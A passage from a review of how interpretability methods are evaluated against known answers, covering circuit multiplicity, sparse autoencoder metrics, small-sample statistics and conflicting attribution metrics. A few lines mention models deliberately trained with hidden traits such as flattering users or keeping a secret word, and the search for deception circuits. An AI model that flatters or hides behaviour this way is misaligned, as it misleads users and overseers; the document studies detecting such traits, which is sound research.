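| Some inputs made more common in training | More circuits and total readings, with no clear effect on matching formulas |

In the experiment on width, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Networks that computed several gates had fewer valid explanations. This is the best support for the idea that realistic networks also have fewer, because a language model has to perform many tasks with the same components. But wider layers increased the number of valid explanations, and language models are far wider than these networks.

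In a larger example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the full task, so the full network has at least that many. But these combined circuits keep almost all of the network's connections, so they provide little evidence about whether it has several compact explanations.

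Evidence from language models is more relevant. Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 that both chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined connections, which is roughly twice the overlap expected by chance. The team found such pairs by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

GPT-2 may not normally use these circuits as two independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. A search over tens of thousands of connections may also assemble a circuit that can do the task but doesn't reflect how the full model does it.

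Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched exhaustively within small groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The models were given two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had shown on a question about the first step alone. This often made the model rank the intermediate answer, "France", above the correct one, "Paris".

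Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs a fresh test. Testing only 12 selected neurons also misses any alternatives elsewhere in the model.

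*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that circuits differed between sentence templates even in sparse models, which are trained to leave most weights at zero. One of these models had 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. The differences could mean that spare routes survive sparse training, but different templates may also need different mechanisms, so the result doesn't show that one prompt has several valid explanations.

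### Accepting more than one answer

A benchmark could give full marks for any member of a set of equivalent circuits. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this approach in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five small language models on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using word sets that ranged from rare to common. The circuits differed, but connections found with one word set also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections found with most word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

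Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery method was sampling from a class of equivalent circuits. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests correctly found a difference.

Different circuits found for the same task can lead to conflicting explanations. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 for circuits for the Mary and John task using thousands of combinations of settings from published software. Mahale summarized each of the 7,561 resulting circuits in a short statement of which layers were responsible and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. Even among circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers were mainly responsible.

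The circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the circuits were not all equally good candidates, and about a third had only ten connections. Mahale's results therefore don't rule out a smaller set of equivalent circuits, but they show that a benchmark builder can't assume every circuit a discovery method returns belongs in that set. The builder would have to test each circuit, and listing them all is possible only in very small networks.

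Another option is to judge an explanation only by whether it helps people predict or control the model, not by whether it is true. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts it. If an engineer only wants to predict XOR's output, either recipe will do. An engineer who wants to disable the behaviour needs more, because removing one circuit may leave another that can still produce it. Someone who takes the pragmatic view therefore has to say which predictions and interventions the explanation must get right.

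### Stating what would make an explanation unique

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu asked researchers to state the assumptions behind their explanations. They argued that a paper making a causal claim should say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports it. It should also list the assumptions the claim depends on, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For a circuit found by replacing activity, one such assumption is that the replacement doesn't activate a parallel route. A high faithfulness score doesn't test this assumption, because the effect could have travelled along that route.

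Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight wholly or partly treated a good score on a metric as support for a causal claim, without separating the two. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. This is weak evidence, because the two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract can omit assumptions that the paper states later. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure.

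Stating an assumption tells other researchers what to test. An explanation that places "A or B" in one neuron of the XOR network assumes that no other neuron could carry it, but Méloux and colleagues searched the network and found that others can. Nobody can search a language model so thoroughly, but researchers can look for a counterexample, as Chen and colleagues did when they penalised connections that an earlier circuit had used.

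## What the tests have in common, where they differ, and why they are hard to build

The eight cases fix the correct answer in different ways, and not all of them compared an internal metric with it.

| Case | Who fixed the answer, and how | Kind of answer | Model | Internal metric | Link to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency rules for LIME and SHAP | Nobody | None | Boosted trees, a small neural network | Identity, separability, stability | Not tested |
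| Planted features | Researchers built or altered the data | Mostly data-level | Image and text classifiers | Mostly none; AXE in one study | AXE picked the true explanation in all ten comparisons, on a test that suited it |
| Hand-built networks | Researchers set the weights | Model-level | Very small networks | Insertion, deletion, Sensitivity-N | Weaker when the network reacted to unfamiliar colors |
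| Sparse autoencoders | Researchers drew the feature directions at random | Data-level | None, only artificial activity | Agreement between runs, explained variance, SAEBench scores | From −0.64 to +0.87 across SAEBench scores and settings |
| Circuits | Researchers compiled a program or trained a network to follow one | Model-level | Very small transformers | Circuit faithfulness | Hardly tested directly; judged by behaviour, 3% to 4% of edited pairs misranked with resampling, about 30% with zero ablation |
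| Written explanations | Researchers edited facts | Model-level, if the edit worked | Mostly 7 to 9 billion weights | Filler Tokens and others | Filler Tokens beat chance on prepared explanations, but not clearly on the model's own |
| Hidden behaviours | Researchers trained the model to have a trait | Model-level | Up to 70 billion weights, and Claude models | Reconstruction, tool scores without an agent | Better reconstruction did not reduce false claims |
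| Several valid explanations | Researchers searched the whole network | Model-level, with many answers | A few neurons | Circuit and causal tests | 45,543 readings passed for one network |

These results can't be combined into a single number because the tests measure different things. The circuit studies compare pairs of circuits, the SAEBench audit ranks 35 dictionaries, and the hidden-behaviour contests record whether an investigator wins.

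Two patterns recur. Metrics that easily detect a badly damaged explanation can still rank intact ones poorly, as Selbæk and Hammer found with noisy curves and Chanin found with SCR. Many results also depended on seemingly minor technical choices. The link between scores and the known answer changed with the color that replaced a removed pixel, the number of dictionary features set to zero, and whether a score kept the sign of a change in probability.

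### Small samples and narrow ranges

When a test ranks only five methods, a rank correlation of 0.9 between an internal metric and a known answer is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. The correlation is 0.9 when the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent methods. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches the known order exactly and four differ from it by one such swap, so a random order has a 5 in 120 chance of giving 0.9 or more. A tester who would also have reported a strong negative correlation must include the five orders that give −0.9 or less, which raises the chance to 10 in 120, a two-sided p-value of about 0.08.

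With four methods, even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.08. The threshold becomes easier to reach as the number of methods grows:

| Methods compared | Smallest rank correlation with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 35 | about 0.34 |

By this standard, much of SCR's variation across synthetic models could be due to chance, since each model has only five autoencoders. Even the last row is too generous for Chanin's main panel, because its 35 autoencoders are five designs at seven settings each and so are not independent trials.

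A low correlation can also mislead, because a real link is hard to detect among methods of similar quality. Suppose an internal metric equals a method's true quality plus a random error. The Pearson correlation between the metric and true quality is then *q*/√(*q*² + *e*²), where *q* and *e* are the standard deviations of true quality across the methods and of the error. If *q* is 0.10 and *e* is 0.05, the correlation is 0.89. If the methods are more alike and *q* is only 0.02, the correlation falls to 0.37, even though the metric's error is the same size.

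This may partly explain why SAEBench's metrics agreed moderately on very different autoencoders and hardly at all on similar ones. Sparse probing with one feature and with ten even ranked the similar autoencoders in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. Adding useless methods would widen the range and raise the correlation, but the test would then mostly show that the metric can separate good methods from useless ones.

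A better response is to find out how small a difference the metric can detect. Chanin calculates that two single scores should differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation between repeats before anyone treats the difference as real. For sparse probing with one feature, that threshold is 0.035. A variant that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and fits its classifiers more carefully lowers the threshold to 0.004.

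### Detailed answers come from unrealistic models

Researchers have so far had to choose between a detailed answer and a realistic model. To know in detail how a model works, they have to build it, constrain its training or search it exhaustively, and each of these keeps the model small or simple. The language models with hidden behaviours are more realistic, but their makers know only one thing about each model, such as that they trained it to flatter users. They don't know which components produce the flattery, so they have no known answer to score a circuit or a dictionary against.

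Haufe and colleagues write that benchmarks with known answers can only partly validate a method, because no benchmark covers every realistic setting, but that they are very useful for finding counterexamples. Limited coverage therefore weakens a good result more than a bad one.

Researchers can partly make up for this by adding a test on a real model that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Chanin scored four autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B at 28 points during training, reasoning that a sound quality metric should not fall as training proceeds. With 500 features, SCR fell just as TPP did, and at its usual setting of 10 features, SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders. Both metrics had already done badly on synthetic features, and these results make it less likely that an oddity of the synthetic data was the cause.

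This reasoning may not always hold. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can make an explanation tool worse at some tasks, and Chanin accepts that a metric could pass all of these checks and still be wrong about language models.

### Showing that the model uses the planted feature and nothing else

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests heatmap methods on images of six shapes (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) placed over busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The correct answer is the area of the shape. The models were about 99% accurate, so the paper considers it reasonable to assume that they relied on the shapes and not on the backgrounds.

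If the backgrounds are unrelated to the classes, such high accuracy shows that the models used the shapes, but not necessarily all of each shape. A network might recognise a triangle by its corners alone. It might also use some of the background as a suppressor variable, to remove noise from the shape.

Hand-built networks like those of Lee and colleagues avoid the problem. For a network that has to be trained, the best option is to measure what it uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this by removing one part of a bird at a time. Their time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, but they point out that the measurement doesn't require an accurate model.

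Removing one part at a time can miss a part that has a substitute, such as the beak when the tail is enough to identify the bird. These birds have six parts, so a tester could check all 64 combinations, but an image with thousands of separate pixels has far too many combinations to check.

### Rankings that change from one benchmark to the next

Five attribution methods appear in both the silhouette test and the table test that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran. When the five are ranked by overlap with the correct answer, the rankings from the two tests have a correlation of 0.67. Random orders would agree at least that well 13% of the time, so the data can't show whether a method's rank on one test predicts its rank on the other.

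A single method's score can vary greatly between datasets. KernelSHAP had an overlap of 0.34 on silhouettes, 0.60 on the table and 0.007 on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their results as support for a "no free lunch" theorem, under which no explanation method can be best at everything. But they also suggest a simpler reason for the low time-series score. KernelSHAP treated each time step as a separate feature, and the series had up to 1,251 of them. Grouping the steps might have changed its rank.

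The link between an internal metric and the truth can also change. On synthetic data from Korznikov and colleagues, four autoencoder designs had similar explained variance but very different recovery. The team also tried the same designs on SynthSAEBench, with two settings for the number of active features:

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
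|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In both tests, most designs combined high explained variance with poor recovery, so Korznikov and colleagues say these results confirm their earlier ones. But the tests differ in how well explained variance ranks autoencoders by recovery. It was almost no help in ranking them in the first test, whereas here its rank correlation with recovery was 0.98 across the eight autoencoders.

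Even this depends on which designs are compared and who trains them. Matryoshka comes last on both measures in the table, but when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the benchmark, it recovered features best despite poor explained variance. The two teams measured recovery differently and compared different sets of designs, and either difference could have affected the result.

Running a method on more benchmarks helps, but it doesn't explain why the rankings conflict. Changing one property of a benchmark at a time, as Chanin did with how common the synthetic features were, is more informative if enough methods are tested to tell a real change from chance.

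### The purpose behind a scoring rule

Even when the correct explanation is known, the ranking of explanation methods can depend on the metric. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used three external metrics to score heatmaps of the bird silhouettes from six methods. LIME came first on two metrics, one of which mainly measures how well a heatmap separates the bird from the background, as LIME's pixel segments do. It came last on the overlap score, which also depends on how credit is divided among the bird's parts, because it got that division wrong. LIME would therefore help someone check whether the model uses the bird at all, but not whether the beak or the tail decided the answer.

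Internal metrics involve the same kind of choice. In a November 2026 paper, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the numbers in an attribution don't have a single fixed meaning. Scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1 could mean that removing the first feature lowers the model's score by 12, that the first feature matters most, or that the first two features are the reasons for the output. Anyone designing a faithfulness metric has to choose which claim to test, which altered inputs to test it on, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form. All eight score an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs, but they differ in these choices.

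Their appendix describes a model for which three metrics each rank a different explanation highest. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one is removed.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
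| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But it is the worst explanation by sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 when the other two are missing. None of the metrics is wrong, but they test different claims, so more accurate measurement wouldn't remove the conflict.

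Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit decisions. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a version of the Shapley value that compares the refused applicant with an approved applicant.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise a model's risk score by 4 together, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the bank's records overstated how much credit the applicant was using, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

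Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work, because it gives no credit to two factors that can each trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank factors in general. They do think the applicant should be compared with someone close to the borderline for approval, because the notice is supposed to show where the applicant fell short.

A benchmark builder can reduce the problem by stating the purpose first and then deriving the scoring rule from it. Haufe and colleagues recommend the same order for developing methods. Developers would find out what users need to know, define it formally, then design and test a method, and leave robustness and similar qualities until last. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal test can easily show whether the definition captures what users meant, and suggest having people from several professions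 agree on it.

### Methods that synthetic data can't test

The features in SynthSAEBench are random directions with no meaning, so nobody can describe one in words or collect texts about it. Chanin's audit therefore could not compare automatic interpretability or causal editing with the known dictionary.

Human concepts need not match a model's features one to one, and Chanin did imitate this property. A model might represent "the letter L" with one feature for the capital and another for the small letter, so some of the synthetic tasks test whether a combination of features is active. This makes sparse probing more realistic, but a tester still has nothing to describe in words.

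Some checks can fill part of the gap by exposing bad metrics. Chanin's shuffled dictionary, for example, left the automatic interpretability score unchanged. Models trained to keep a secret word go further because they contain a real concept that the tester knows. But each of these models provides only one known answer, while SynthSAEBench provides 16,384.

### Tuning to a public benchmark

Once a benchmark is public, developers can adjust a method until it scores well, and the score then partly measures how long they tried. In Chanin's repeated runs, for example, TPP with 50 features gave one autoencoder an average score of 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. If the variation follows a bell curve, a developer who ran the test 20 times and reported the best result would get about 0.133 on average, roughly 40% higher with no change to the autoencoder.

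Developers can also choose among benchmarks and metrics, which Haufe and colleagues note could make their own methods look especially faithful. Barez and colleagues list carefully selected examples and missing baselines among the field's current problems.

The most direct protection is to keep the test data secret, as the competition site planned around XAI-TRIS does. But entrants still know that every correct answer is a T or an L. A program that searched for those shapes and ignored the model would do well on the hidden images too. A tester could expose such a program by including networks for which the planted feature is useless, as in the watermark experiment on cats and dogs.

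Korznikov and colleagues recommend that developers of new sparse autoencoders do a similar check by running the three nearly random baselines on whichever metrics they use to argue for their design. They also recommend repeating the comparison from several random starts where possible. Developers can still tune for a better score, but that score is less impressive if a nearly random dictionary gets almost the same one.

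### Whether there is one correct answer to find

The November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues finds that research into the internal workings of networks still has no widely accepted standard for evaluation. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and circuits by faithfulness, so it is hard to say which approach is ahead. The review proposes judging every method on five qualities:

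- **Attribution faithfulness:** importance scores match the measured effects of interventions.
- **Completeness:** the explanation covers most of the behaviour.
- **Stability:** the findings survive changes such as a new random start or a reworded prompt.
- **Causal validity:** the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.
- **Human interpretability:** people who see the explanation predict or repair the model better.

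The review says that no single quality is enough, which is a clear improvement on judging a method by consistency alone. But none of the five qualities involves comparing an explanation with an answer fixed in advance. The review calls the effects of interventions "ground-truth" effects, although these effects depend on the kind of ablation used. It mentions synthetic tasks with known circuits only as a direction for future benchmarks.

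Barez and colleagues give an example of how a careful explanation can pass the available tests and still need revising. Researchers had trained small networks on group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes addition on a clock face. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account. Barez and colleagues conclude that current findings should be treated as the best explanations so far.

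They are also cautious about explanations that come from a stand-in for the model. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, may reproduce a model's activity through a different calculation, so failing to find a mechanism for deception in the stand-in doesn't show that the model has none. They recommend narrower claims, such as that researchers found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

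Finally, the review raises the question of whether explanations of this kind have an objective correct answer. Researchers can describe the same component at different levels, for example as "a previous-token copier" or by the structure of its weights. When several explanations fit all the evidence, as in the XOR networks, Barez and colleagues leave open whether to accept them all or keep looking for a single one.

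This doubt is less serious for a benchmark than for an ordinary language model, because the builder can name the level of description beforehand. For a compiled program, that level is the program's steps. The builder can't claim that this level is the only valid one, so a fair benchmark has to accept equivalent descriptions. But some explanations are wrong at any level, such as one in which the x-counting network ignores the letters. Nobody has chosen a level for an ordinary language model, so researchers who disagree about an explanation may first have to agree on what kind of description they want.
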